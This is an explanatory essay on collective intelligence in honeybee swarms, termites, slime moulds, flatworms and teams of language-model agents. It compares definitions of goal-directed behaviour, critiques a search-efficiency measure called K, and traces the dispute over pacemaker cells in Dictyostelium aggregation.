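# Collective intelligence in cells, swarms and machines: can a group pursue a goal without a central controller?

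## What collective intelligence means from cells to machines

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems through the interaction of its members. Researchers apply the term to human teams, insect colonies, schools of fish, living tissues, groups of robots and, more recently, cooperating AI programs. In many cases the group reaches a result that no member seems to plan, and much of the research tries to explain how.

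When a honeybee colony divides, thousands of bees leave the hive and cluster on a branch while scouts search for a new home. The scouts advertise the cavities they find by dancing. Although most scouts inspect only one or a few cavities, the swarm tends to settle on one of the best sites.

A planarian, a kind of flatworm, can regrow its whole body from a fragment. When a cut separates neighbouring cells, those on one side build a head and those on the other build a tail.

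In the third case, the members are language-model agents, which are language models that act over many steps using tools and messages. Several of them share a programming task. Sometimes an orchestrator (an agent or program) divides the task and assigns the pieces, and sometimes the agents read one another's messages and pick up whatever remains undone.

The swarm, the worm and the AI team all reach what looks like a goal, though no bee has compared all the sites and no cell at the wound is in contact with the whole body. It is therefore unclear where the goal is held and whether each group has a central controller, meaning a single part or outside source that holds the goal and directs the other parts towards it. The AI team is harder to classify because a person wrote its instructions. The answer depends partly on facts about each system and partly on what "collective intelligence" means,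 and researchers use the term in at least four ways.

### Four uses of the term

The most common use of the term "collective intelligence" compares a group with its members. O'Bryan, Beier and Salas (2020), in *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence*, reserve it for groups that do better than individuals because interaction produces better insights or abilities. Leonard and Levin (2022), in *Collective intelligence as a public good*, measure it by subtracting what the members achieve on their own from what the group achieves, with an allowance for the attention, energy and other resources used. The group may do something no member could do alone, such as carrying an object too large for any one animal, or do something better, such as identifying threats more reliably. A group that does worse than its members, or merely behaves differently,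 does not qualify. A high score on this measure doesn't show who, if anyone, is in charge, because a group with a central controller may well qualify. Leonard and Levin point out that a central unit with access to every measurement can get the most out of a system, as in air traffic control, and that decentralized control becomes attractive when the system is large, communication is unreliable or the centre might fail.

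Psychologists who test human groups often use "collective intelligence" to mean a group's general ability across different tasks. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, general intelligence or *g*, summarizes that pattern. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, which tested 699 people in 192 groups on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. One factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43 to 44 per cent of the variation in scores. It correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (.15), and more strongly with their skill at reading emotions from people's eyes (.26) and with equal turn-taking in conversation. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reported in *g versus c* that every replication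 attempt independent of Woolley's team had failed at least in part, while all the team's own attempts had succeeded. Across 857 groups, they put the correlation between *c* and performance on separate tasks at .26. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), including Woolley, pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* and reported strong support for a general factor, best predicted by how the groups collaborated. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) objected in *High-performing teams* that the pool held only the team's own studies; in their own small sample of 29 groups, two factors fitted better than one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) have since analysed a pool of the same size in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, and favour a hierarchy with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. Some consistency across tasks is probably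 real, but researchers have not settled how it is structured or how far it differs from the members' own ability.

Even if *c* holds up, it only compares groups with other groups, so a team could score high and still do worse than its best member working alone. The measure also requires a group that can take a varied set of tests, which a regenerating worm cannot do.

Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, a report on a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, argue that the components of a collectively intelligent system must themselves have some agency, intelligence or ability to react to their environment, and that this must be central to how the whole becomes intelligent. A large number of interacting components is not enough. One of their examples comes from the complexity scientist Jessica Flack. Monkeys in a group watch one another fight, and each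 forms a rough idea of who would beat whom. A monkey then visibly signals submission to those it takes to be stronger. Together the signals give a more reliable ranking than any single monkey's impression, which spares the group some dangerous fights and lets a few clearly dominant animals break up quarrels. Flack calls this process collective computation and distinguishes it from collective intelligence, since the same kind of process can also produce collective stupidity.

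This definition's weakness is that it requires so little competence. A thermostat reacts to its environment, and arguably a transistor does too. The definition therefore has to rely mostly on its second condition, which one could check by asking whether the group would keep its ability if simpler parts replaced the competent ones.

McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, go furthest by proposing one concept for every scale of biology, from molecular networks through cells and tissues to swarms. (This is Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, not Leonard's co-author, the Princeton ecologist Simon Levin.) They follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. An obstacle can stop a bar magnet from moving towards another magnet, whereas an intelligent system looks for a way round. Each level of a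 living body does this in its own problem space, which is the set of states it can be in, the possible moves between them, and the limits on those moves and the effort they take. For an ant colony, that space may be the ground around the nest. For an embryo, it is the range of possible anatomies. Tadpoles whose facial organs start out in the wrong places still become normal frogs, because the organs travel by unusual routes. McMillen and Levin add that a group finds more routes than one member can because it can survey more space and time.

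On this account, a brain is also a collective, with neurons as its members, and no sharp line divides a swarm from a mind that seems centralized. This breadth is attractive, but if brains, beehives and films of bacteria all count as collectively intelligent, the term excludes few living systems apart from those that fail as soon as their usual way of reaching a goal is blocked.

### Swarms, superorganisms and other neighbouring terms

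Researchers mostly use the term "swarm intelligence" for groups of relatively simple animals, and they look for its source in the members' interactions rather than in any one member's ability. O'Bryan and colleagues give the example of a school of fish in which each fish heads for its own imprecise estimate of a target while trying to stay with the rest. Because the fish stay together, their errors partly cancel, and the school tends to end up closer to the target than a lone fish would. The "wisdom of the crowd" relies on a similar cancelling of errors, but someone outside the group collects independent estimates and combines them, as the statistician Francis Galton did with fairgoers' guesses at the weight of an ox.

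Self-organization is order that arises from interactions among parts rather than from a leader or plan. It can occur without intelligence. Wind ripples on sand, for example, are self-organized but solve no problem. Intelligence can also occur without self-organization. O'Bryan and colleagues note that members of a human team usually work consciously towards a group solution and know how the group as a whole is doing, whereas an animal in a self-organized group acts without attending to the overall pattern.

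None of these terms implies consciousness. McMillen and Levin say they make no claim about first-person experience in cell groups and do not equate what such groups do with human thought. The other three definitions also concern performance, so a system with no inner life could satisfy any of them.

The idea of the superorganism is older. In 1911 the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued that an ant colony is an organism because it behaves as a unit, grows, reproduces, and divides into queens and males, which he likened to germ cells, and workers, which he likened to the rest of the body. He adopted the word "superorganism" in 1928. Theraulaz and Bonabeau (1999), in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, judge that the analogy had no explanatory value, because it listed likenesses between colonies and bodies without giving a mechanism that would produce them. Wheeler himself had called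 the colony a "different and at present inexplicable emergent level". At the other extreme, the French biologist Étienne Rabaud held that each insect behaves as if it were alone, and that a shared nest is just a collection of individual works. Neither position explained how insects that seemed to pay little attention to one another could build a nest that looked planned.

### Local rules and stigmergy

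After studying how termites of the genus *Bellicositermes* rebuild their nests, the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé concluded in 1959 that termites coordinate their work mainly through the nest itself. When a worker comes across a particular arrangement of building material, the arrangement triggers a building action. That action changes the arrangement, which triggers the next action by the same termite or any other that passes. Grassé named this stigmergy, from the Greek words for "sting" and "work". *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) describes the principle in general terms as work leaving a trace in the environment that stimulates further work. The agents then perform tasks in the right order without planning, control or direct contact.

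Stigmergy depends on local rules, under which each part responds only to its own state and immediate surroundings. Local rules can also work without lasting traces, when members sense one another directly. Leonard and Levin describe a rule for robots that must spread out to monitor a region, for instance to track pollution. Each robot works out which locations are closer to it than to any other robot, then moves to the centre of that patch. To do this, it needs only the relative positions of its nearest neighbours. The team ends up covering the region, though no robot has a map of the final arrangement. The engineer who chose the rule did have that arrangement in mind, which is one reason "no central controller" means something different for robots than for termites.

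The solitary wasp *Paralastor* follows such rules when it builds a mud funnel over its nest hole. It works in five stages, and the end of each stage supplies the stimulus for the next. Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount an experiment, published in 1978, in which Smith made a round hole in the neck of a partly built funnel. The hole matched the stimulus that normally starts construction, so the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first. An elaborate, orderly structure is therefore weak evidence that its builder is pursuing it as a goal. The tadpole's organs reach the normal face even from an abnormal start, whereas the wasp failed to correct for a small disturbance.

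Researchers are still studying what the termites respond to. Many computer models assume a "cement pheromone", a scent that workers add to the building material, but Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, call the experimental evidence for it weak. They gave small groups of *Coptotermes gestroi* termites a disk of moist clay with either two pillars or a thin wall on it, and scattered unscented pellets over the disk. The termites picked up pellets all over the disk and dropped them mainly at the tips of the pillars and along the disk's edge. Pillar tips are both high and sharply curved, so the team used the wall to test height and curvature separately. The wall's top edge had the same height throughout but curved most at the two ends, and in 7 of the 11 wall experiments the deposits concentrated there. Curvature could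 not explain the deposits along the disk's edge, where the surface was nearly flat. Evaporation could explain both patterns, since it is strongest where a surface bulges most and moist clay met dry plastic at the disk's edge. Facchini and colleagues conclude that termites probably sense curvature through evaporation. If so, Grassé's general mechanism still holds, but the termites respond to a physical cue instead of the special scent that modellers had assumed.

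### What a concept for every substrate must do

A substrate is the material a system is made of, such as cells, insects, robots or software. A concept that applies across substrates is useful if it identifies the same property in each and if a finding about one then supports a prediction about another. The superorganism analogy failed the second condition, because knowing that workers resemble body cells did not help anyone predict what a colony would do next.

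Stigmergy does better because the relation between trace and further work is the same whether the builder is a wasp or a machine. The same test applies to both: changing the trace while leaving the workers alone should change the work. *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* takes up a hypothesis about how humidity guides mound-building and tries the mechanism in a robot. The structure of the process transfers to machines, but the particular cue need not, since evaporation would be of no use to a team of software agents.

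McMillen and Levin would keep using a word like "intelligence" for cells if it improves prediction and control and suggests new experiments. They answer the objection that cells merely follow chemistry by pointing out that brains do too. That is a fair reply, but their standard is looser than the one above, because tools from behavioural science might be useful in cells and in ants for unrelated reasons. For example, they suggest that recruitment may be a central competency at every scale. Ants call in helpers when a task is large, and frog cells that experimenters have altered to start an eye often draw in unaltered neighbours when there are too few altered cells to finish it. So far this is only a resemblance. It would be a shared property in the stronger sense if, say, a relation measured in ants between the size of a task and the number of helpers also held, suitably rescaled, in frog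 cells.

Much of what biologists know about swarms concerns animals that react to what is next to them. A language-model agent can often read the whole task description and every message its teammates have sent, which makes it more like a member of a human team. O'Bryan and colleagues warn that access to this global information can change how a group passes information along and reaches decisions. Whether a result about ants applies to a team of AI agents may therefore depend on how much each agent can see, even among teams built from the same model.

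## What makes behaviour goal-directed

Comparing ants, AI agents and regrowing worms requires a definition of a goal that does not depend on what the system is made of. Under the weakest definition in use, behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to reach the same end from different starting points and despite disturbance. This does not require wanting, planning or awareness, so it can apply to a tissue or a machine. It also covers objects that few people would say have a goal, which stricter definitions are meant to exclude.

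### Feedback and setpoints

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* credits it with leading Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and a goal.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified the behaviour of objects without considering their internal workings. They called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for its own response, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. The behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful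 in this sense, but that of a clock is not, because although the clock was built for a purpose, its movement has no final condition.

The torpedo works by negative feedback, which means that its current error controls its behaviour in a way that reduces the error. In the simplest case the correction is proportional to the error:

$$u = -k\,(x - x^*)$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the correction, $k$ is how strongly the system reacts, and $x^*$ is the setpoint, the state that a self-correcting system returns to when disturbed. For a thermostat, $x$ is the room temperature and $x^*$ is the temperature set on the dial, although a basic thermostat only switches the heating on and off.

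A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots, corrects again and swings more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings further as they bring a glass of water to their mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback of this kind. The concept of feedback was thus of some use across substrates, since a fault familiar from machines led to a hypothesis about nerves.

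The definition has two problems. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also list purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast for the snake to correct on the way. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that a salmon may swim towards its home stream after the stream has dried up. Its behaviour seems to have a goal, but nothing exists at the goal to send it a signal.

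### The same end by different means

McMillen and Levin take their test from William James, who asked whether something can reach the same end by different means. This test is more demanding than the cybernetic one and half a century older. In James's example, iron filings drawn to a magnet press against a card that covers its poles and stay there, whereas Romeo, finding a wall between himself and Juliet, climbs it or goes round.

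James also discussed experiments that changed the animal instead of its surroundings. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. An obstacle and an injury are different disturbances, and a system may cope with only one of them.

Passing James's test does not show that a system plans. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and they appear to scan the route first. Okasha cites experiments in which the spider followed a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by the horizontal lines in its view.

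### Three contexts in which biologists attribute goals

Some disagreement about goals comes from running together different kinds of claim. Okasha separates three contexts in which biologists make them.

In the first, biologists and philosophers ask what is common to processes that reliably reach an endpoint, such as embryonic development, temperature regulation and migration. The philosopher Ernest Nagel named two features, plasticity and persistence. A plastic process can reach its end by various paths and from various starting points, and a persistent one compensates for disturbances along the way. The biologist Ernst Mayr held instead that an evolved program inside the organism encodes the goal. Okasha doubts both accounts, because behaviour alone does not settle which of many possible endpoints is the goal, and genes respond too much to their surroundings to work as a fixed program.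 He also suspects that these processes may have little in common except that they remind people of someone pursuing an aim, since knowing how a salamander regrows a leg does not explain how a salmon finds its stream. The cerebellum hypothesis is weak evidence against that suspicion. Okasha thinks the most promising candidate for an objective property shared by these processes is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the process, whether or not anything is conscious of it.

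Researchers who study animal minds use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behaviour that results from a mental representation of a goal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson tests this with rats that press a lever for a reward. If the experimenter makes the reward unattractive and a rat still presses the lever, Dickinson classes the behaviour as a habit. An insect that flies towards light has a goal in Nagel's sense but probably not in this one.

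The third context is evolutionary explanation, where biologists describe an organism as if it were trying to survive and reproduce. They may explain why worker honeybees evolved to eat other workers' eggs by saying that the workers want the queen's offspring reared instead, although the bees have no such desire. Okasha thinks this way of talking is useful where the organism has unity of purpose, that is, where its parts work towards a single overall goal and not against one another. It doesn't work for an ant infected with a liver fluke, because the ant climbs a blade of grass every evening, which helps the parasite by making a sheep more likely to eat the ant.

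The same behaviour can have different goals, depending on what "goal" means. Some freshwater plankton move up and down each day, and experiments with artificial lamps can show that they do this to keep the light around them roughly constant. Okasha notes, however, that the evolutionary benefit is probably something that varies with light, such as avoiding predators. Likewise, saying that a bee swarm's goal is a good nest site could mean that the swarm corrects its course towards one, that something in the swarm represents one, or that evolution favoured swarms that found one. Evidence for the evolutionary claim is not evidence for the other two.

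### A marble, a magnet, a thermostat and an amoeba

Four simple systems show how far the definitions differ.

| System | Same end from different starts and after a push? | Corrects an error using its own energy? | Finds another way when blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No, gravity moves it | No |
| Magnet drawn to another magnet | Only while the path is clear | No, it detects no error | No |
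| Thermostat | Yes, within the heater's power | Yes | No, it has one means |
| Amoeba climbing a chemical gradient | Yes, over short distances | Yes | Often |

The marble is hard to exclude because, near the bottom of a smooth bowl, the force pulling it back is proportional to its distance from the centre, so it obeys the same equation as the proportional controller above. Someone with only a record of its positions could not tell it from a machine with a sensor and a motor. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude it because its behaviour is passive, but they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, since the bird controls energy that remains outside it. A bird that soars towards a particular ridge is surely as purposeful as a torpedo. Nagel added a third condition, "orthogonality", to rule out results of simple physical law such as the marble's return to the centre. Okasha finds the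 condition obscure, and judges that no purely behavioural definition has managed to exclude the marble while also picking out one goal and allowing for failure.

McMillen and Levin, who deny the magnet intelligence, are still content to call its movement simple goal-directed behaviour.

A thermostat corrects deviations from its setpoint, but if the boiler fails it can only keep signalling for heat. An engineer could add a backup heater that switches on when the boiler fails. The thermostat would then have two means to one end, at least for the one failure the engineer foresaw. James's test is therefore informative only when neither a designer nor evolution has specifically prepared the system for the obstacle.

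The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* moves towards higher concentrations of a chemical attractant, cyclic AMP. For *Seeing around corners* (2020), Tweedy, Thomason and colleagues put these cells into tiny mazes filled evenly with the attractant, so there was no gradient to follow at first. Only one route led to a large reservoir of attractant. The cells created a gradient by breaking down the attractant around them. As they approached a junction, attractant diffused out of short dead ends and the cells broke that down too, so the open route was more attractive by the time they arrived. In the team's computer model, fewer than 10 per cent of cells entered dead ends shorter than 250 micrometres, and 40 per cent entered those longer than 600. Real cells behaved much as the model predicted.

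When Tweedy and colleagues used a form of the attractant that the cells could not break down, the cells made almost no progress. In other mazes, a short dead end led to a small well of attractant near the junction, and this "mirage" drew cells away from the large reservoir. So the amoebae get round obstacles by following the local gradient they jointly create, without a map of the maze.

### Scoring a search

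Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, replace the yes-or-no question of whether behaviour is goal-directed with a number. They start from the problem space, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed to describe problem-solving in people and computers, and define it with five parts. They use the amoeba as an example.

- *States* are the relevant configurations the system can be in. For the amoeba these are about 500 patches of its outer layer.
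- *Operators* are the moves from one state to another, each with a cost. The amoeba pushes out a pseudopod, a temporary bulge about 3 micrometres long, roughly every 15 seconds.
- *Constraints* are the moves that physics rules out, such as a bulge that would tear the membrane.
- *Evaluation* assigns each state a value. Here it is based on the energy the cell spends on moving.
- The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the system can take into account. They put it at about one for the amoeba, because the attractant needs only a third of a second to diffuse across the cell.

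They put a flatworm's horizon at about 22,000 one-second steps, because one phase of its stem cells' division cycle lasts about six hours. They describe such figures as educated guesses. The length of a cell-cycle phase is weak evidence that anything in the worm looks six hours ahead.

The measure itself is

$$K = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}\right)$$

where $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the average cost of reaching the goal by random moves and $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the average cost for the system under study. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each extra point means a search ten times cheaper.

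Suppose the goal lies at the far end of a line 100 steps long. A blind walker steps forwards or backwards with equal probability, except at the start, where it can only go forwards. The walker reaches position 1 in one step, then needs three more on average to reach position 2, because it may first step back. Each further position takes two steps more on average than the one before. The average total is therefore the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, which is 10,000. A direct walk takes 100 steps, so $K = \log_{10}(10{,}000/100) = 2$.

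On a line of 1,000 steps, the same direct walker would score 3. Chis-Ciure and Levin hold that K corrects for the difficulty of the task because it measures performance relative to chance, but here the score rises with the length of the line even though the walker's method stays the same. K also depends on the wall at the start. Without it, the blind walker could wander indefinitely in the wrong direction, so its average time, and therefore K, would be infinite.

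They also propose adding up the K values of independent stages, which would show how much each level of a body contributes to the whole. This works when the savings multiply, as when each dial of a combination lock is solved separately, but not for consecutive legs of a journey. The two halves of the 100-step line have K values of about 1.7 and 2.2, which add up to 3.9, but the K value of the whole walk is 2.

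### The amoeba and flatworm estimates

For the amoeba, Chis-Ciure and Levin compare travel times over 100 micrometres, or ten cell lengths. They estimate the time for a blind search by dividing the distance squared by the cell's random motility, a measure of how fast it spreads out when it wanders. With a motility of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute, this gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They use 100 seconds for a cell that follows a gradient, which is 150 to 200 times faster than the blind search and gives a K between 2.18 and 2.30.

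The source of the motility figure, *Hypoxia triggers collective aerotactic migration in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Cochet-Escartin, Demircigil and colleagues, 2021), reports 19.2 in normal air and 40.2 at very low oxygen, and K varies only from about 2.2 to 2.5 across that range. The 100-second travel time affects K more. Chis-Ciure and Levin themselves describe the cell as advancing 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. At that speed the trip takes 500 seconds, K is about 1.5, and the cell is 30 to 40 times faster than chance.

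The flatworm estimate is far larger but has much less evidence behind it. In an earlier experiment by Emmons-Bell and colleagues, barium chloride, which blocks certain ion channels, destroyed the heads of most of the worms. The worms stayed in the solution and by day 37 had grown new heads that tolerated it. About 2,700 gene transcripts, 1.98 per cent of the total, were active at different levels in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires a change in a specific set of ten of those genes. There are about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ such sets. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new set every 30 hours, testing them all would take about $6 \times 10^{27}$ seconds. The worms took $3.2 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, so K is about 21.

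Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum, since they leave out genes that did not respond and any later changes to the proteins. But nobody measured the figure of ten genes. If five were enough, the same calculation would give a K of about 8.6. If a billion sets of ten would work, K would drop from 21 to about 12. The calculation also assumes that partial solutions don't help the blind search. If each helpful change made a cell slightly more tolerant on its own, 100,000 cells could between them test each of the 2,700 genes on its own within one division cycle, and a fairly crude search might be enough. The worm may not have searched at all in those 37 days. If it already had a general response to this kind of stress, the search happened during its evolution, and K would be just as high.

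A score of 21 against 2 therefore does not show whether flatworms are more intelligent than amoebae, or by how much. *Cognition spaces* (2026), which Levin co-wrote, states that there is still no unified framework for comparing cognitive systems.

### Does the slope belong to the problem or to the solver?

If the 100-step line is tilted, a bead placed at the top goes straight to the end. Compared with a blind walker on a level line, the bead scores 2, the same as the direct walker. But the slope could also be treated as part of the problem, a constraint that forbids uphill moves. Then the blind walker can only go down too, so it also takes 100 steps, and K is 0. Chis-Ciure and Levin insist that the blind walker face exactly the same constraints and costs as the system under study. This rule is sensible, but it does not settle whether the slope is a constraint or part of the bead's own contribution.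 They respond to such worries by saying that K makes these choices explicit. It does, but the bead's score still depends entirely on how the slope is classified.

The amoeba's case is stronger because its blind counterpart has been observed. Cochet-Escartin and colleagues tracked cells in uniform surroundings, with no gradient to follow, and the cells wandered. A cell has to detect the gradient and spend its own energy on moving, rather than being pushed by it, so it is reasonable to count the gradient as part of the problem and the detecting as part of the solver. The bead has nothing similar that could be removed to leave it wandering on the same slope. No one has observed a blind counterpart of the flatworm.

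Adding obstacles helps to separate these cases. If there is a dip halfway down the slope, the bead stops there and scores worse than the blind walker, which eventually reaches the end. Many amoebae, by contrast, get through a maze with dead ends. Averaging K over a range of obstacles would therefore be more informative than a single score on a clear path. It would also fit Chis-Ciure and Levin's own definition of intelligence, which includes reaching the goal despite unforeseen obstacles. However, the average would depend on which obstacles someone chose. The *Paralastor* wasp, for example, looks competent until an experimenter makes a hole in its funnel.

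Obstacles alone do not fully fix the measure either, because a stream also flows around a boulder. A better test is to change the information a system uses while leaving its real situation alone. A candle near a thermostat's sensor will switch off the heating in a cold room. An artificial lamp misleads the plankton, and a small well of attractant misleads the amoeba. But nothing can mislead a stream about which way is downhill without changing the slope itself. This test also makes Okasha's idea of an inner state that represents the goal partly testable by experiment, since a system that can be wrong about its distance from a goal must have something that registers that distance. The thermostat passes, which seems right because it has a goal in a minimal sense, with only one way of reaching it.

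A thermostat relies on a single sensor to measure how far the room is from its target temperature, so a candle near that sensor misleads the whole system. In a school of fish whose members' mistakes partly cancel, misleading one fish should shift the school's course only slightly. The school can correct its course as a whole even though no single fish measures the deviation for all of them.

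## What counts as a central controller

Even in a school of fish that corrects its course collectively, something could still be in charge. One fish might start each turn, for example, or all of them might respond to the same current. When researchers write that a group has no central controller, they may be denying any of five things:

- A leader who gives orders. The orchestrator of a team of AI agents may be one, and an ant that knows the way may briefly lead others.
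- A pacemaker or signalling centre, which sets when the others act. Certain cells in the heart do this by starting each beat.
- A plan or program copied into every part.
- A signal broadcast to all parts from a common source. In a fruit fly embryo, cells respond to a chemical gradient that comes from the mother.
- A designer, trainer or selection process that fixed the parts' rules beforehand.

A system can have some of these and lack others. A hundred alarm clocks can ring together at seven with no leader and no signals between them, because someone set them all for seven the night before.

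Control by a leader is the most demanding of the five. According to Seeley (2002), in *When Is Self-Organization Used in Biological Systems?*, information scattered among the parts has to reach a central body, which has to combine it, choose a course of action and then send out instructions. An animal's nervous system largely works this way. No insect colony has a communication network that could do it, and the queen just lays eggs. Without central control, ants sometimes work against each other, with some carrying the brood out of an old nest while others carry it back in, but a colony usually survives the loss of any one member.

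A central controller has to hold the goal and direct the other parts towards it. The other four kinds of control may meet only part of this definition. A pacemaker directs the timing but doesn't need to hold a goal. A copied plan may contain the goal, but every part has a copy, so the control isn't central. A broadcast qualifies only if its source holds the goal, so a drill sergeant with a loudspeaker counts but the sunrise doesn't. A designer may have had the goal in mind, but often no longer directs anything once the system is running.

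### The pacemaker dispute

*Dictyostelium discoideum*, the amoeba that gets through mazes by breaking down an attractant, is a cellular slime mould. The amoebae live separately while they have bacteria to eat. When they starve, thousands gather into a mound, which turns into a crawling slug and then into a stalk that holds up spores.

For years, biologists assumed that special "founder" or "pacemaker" cells made the others gather, but nobody managed to identify these cells. In *Emergence*, Johnson (2002) traces the theory to Brian Shaffer, who explained in 1962 how such cells could attract the rest with a chemical signal that each cell passed on.

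In 1970 the physicist Evelyn Fox Keller and the applied mathematician Lee Segel published a model with no special cells. In simplified form, it has one equation for the density of amoebae, $a$, and one for the concentration of attractant, $c$:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial t} = \mu \nabla^2 a - \nabla\cdot(\chi\, a \nabla c), \qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = f a - k c + D \nabla^2 c$$

The amoebae wander at random, at a rate set by $\mu$, and drift towards higher concentrations of attractant with a sensitivity $\chi$. Each amoeba releases attractant at rate $f$, which breaks down at rate $k$ and diffuses at a rate set by $D$. Keller and Segel (1971), in *Model for Chemotaxis*, justified the drift term by showing that cells that each sense the chemical locally will, on average, move along its gradient.

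In a perfectly even layer of amoebae there is no gradient, so nothing happens. Suppose that chance makes one broad patch slightly denser than the rest. The patch releases more attractant, which draws cells in, while random wandering spreads them out again. With an average density of $a_0$, the patch grows if

$$\chi f a_0 > \mu k$$

Identical cells can aggregate once they are crowded enough, are sensitive enough to attractant or release enough of it. Above this threshold, uneven patches grow into clusters instead of fading.

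The model shows that clustering does not require pacemaker cells, but real slime moulds may still have them. Real cells release attractant in pulses, which some cell or group of cells must start, whereas the model's cells release it steadily.

Biologists were unimpressed. Keller told Johnson that after her seminars they would ask, "Where's the founder cell? Where's the pacemaker?" According to *Learning About Life* (Resnick, 1994), most researchers went on assuming for another decade that pacemaker cells existed, until further work by Cohen and Hagan in 1981 began to change their minds. Keller later wrote that they had treated the question as "in some sense foreclosed". Resnick sees this as an example of a "centralized mindset", in which people expect every pattern to come from a leader or from a "seed", an unevenness present from the start.

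In *Feminism and Science*, Keller (1982) argues that the preference went beyond slime moulds, and that biologists had repeatedly favoured theories with a "master molecule" over theories in which control lies in the interactions of the whole cell, partly because of ideology. This may explain why the pacemaker theory was popular, but it is not evidence that the theory was false. *Dictyostelium* (Durston, 2013), a review by a biologist who studied the waves in the 1970s, still says that early centres presumably contain cells that can pulse on their own. That would conflict with Keller and Segel's view only if those cells were a special kind.

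### How the signal spreads

The signal is a relay of cyclic AMP, the same attractant as in the maze experiments:

1. A starving cell releases a pulse of cyclic AMP.
2. The pulse diffuses a short distance before enzymes outside the cells break it down.
3. A neighbour that detects enough of it releases a pulse of its own and moves towards the source.
4. The neighbour then enters a refractory period, during which it can neither fire again nor change direction.
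5. Its pulse sets off cells further out, and they do the same.

The wave of firing therefore travels outwards while the cells move inwards. A cell that has just fired is still refractory, so it does not turn round to follow the wave that has passed. Two waves that meet cancel each other because each runs into cells that have just fired. If one centre fires more often than another, their waves meet a little closer to the slower centre each time, until the faster centre takes over the whole area.

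Vidal-Henriquez and Gholami (2019), in *Spontaneous center formation in Dictyostelium discoideum*, simulated how centres might arise. They placed cells with identical chemistry at random. When enzymes broke down the attractant at a moderate rate, the areas that happened to be denser began to pulse by themselves, while sparser areas could only relay the waves. Most of the layer pulsed together when breakdown was slower, and the layer stayed quiet when breakdown was faster.

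A small cluster does not pulse because its cyclic AMP leaks into the surroundings too quickly to trigger the cells. In one simulation, a row of 34 adjacent cells never pulsed. Clusters above a critical size did pulse, and larger ones pulsed more often. *Pacemakers in aggregation fields of Dictyostelium discoideum* likewise treats whether a single cell could be a pacemaker as a balance between the cyclic AMP it makes by stimulating itself and the amount it loses.

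These simulations fit neither of Resnick's two expectations well. The dense patches are a kind of seed, but nobody put them there, and a different random arrangement of the same cells would produce centres elsewhere.

### From single cells to rotating waves

Ford, Manhart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling periodic long-range signalling to drive a morphogenetic transition*, filmed cells with a fluorescent marker showing each cell's cyclic AMP level. During roughly the first four hours of starvation, the cells fired out of step, about once every 12 minutes on average. After a minimum wait, a cell's chance of firing did not depend on when it had last fired, and most pulses did not start a wave. Ford and colleagues conclude that individual pacemaker cells do not organize the waves, but allow that a dense cluster might act as a pacemaker, since at least one member would usually be ready to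 fire.

Circular waves appeared after four to five hours, and rotating spirals about an hour later. A spiral forms when a wave breaks and its loose end curls into cells that have recovered from firing. The spiral then sustains itself, sending out another wave with each turn around its core. As the spirals sped up from about 5.5 to 3.5 minutes per turn, they displaced the slower centres that produced circular waves.

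Slime mould aggregation has a pacemaker, because the core of a spiral sets the timing for a whole territory. This pacemaker is a pattern of activity that circulates as the cells around the core fire in turn. A cell that fired slightly ahead of its neighbours in one wave had a 60 per cent chance of doing so again in the next, which suggests a short-lived tendency to fire early rather than a permanent class of leaders. Ford and colleagues mention a similar case in the heart, where waves during fibrillation can drive the muscle independently of its normal pacemaker.

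Ford and colleagues also found that the spirals sped up well before the cells became much more crowded. Crowding may therefore help explain where the first centres appear, but not why later waves come faster. They attribute the acceleration to feedback, in which frequent waves make the cells quicker to fire, which makes the waves more frequent.

### Removing or replacing the suspected leader

The obvious way to test whether a member leads the group is to remove that member. If the group then fails, it depended on that member. If the group continues, the result is harder to interpret because another member may have taken over.

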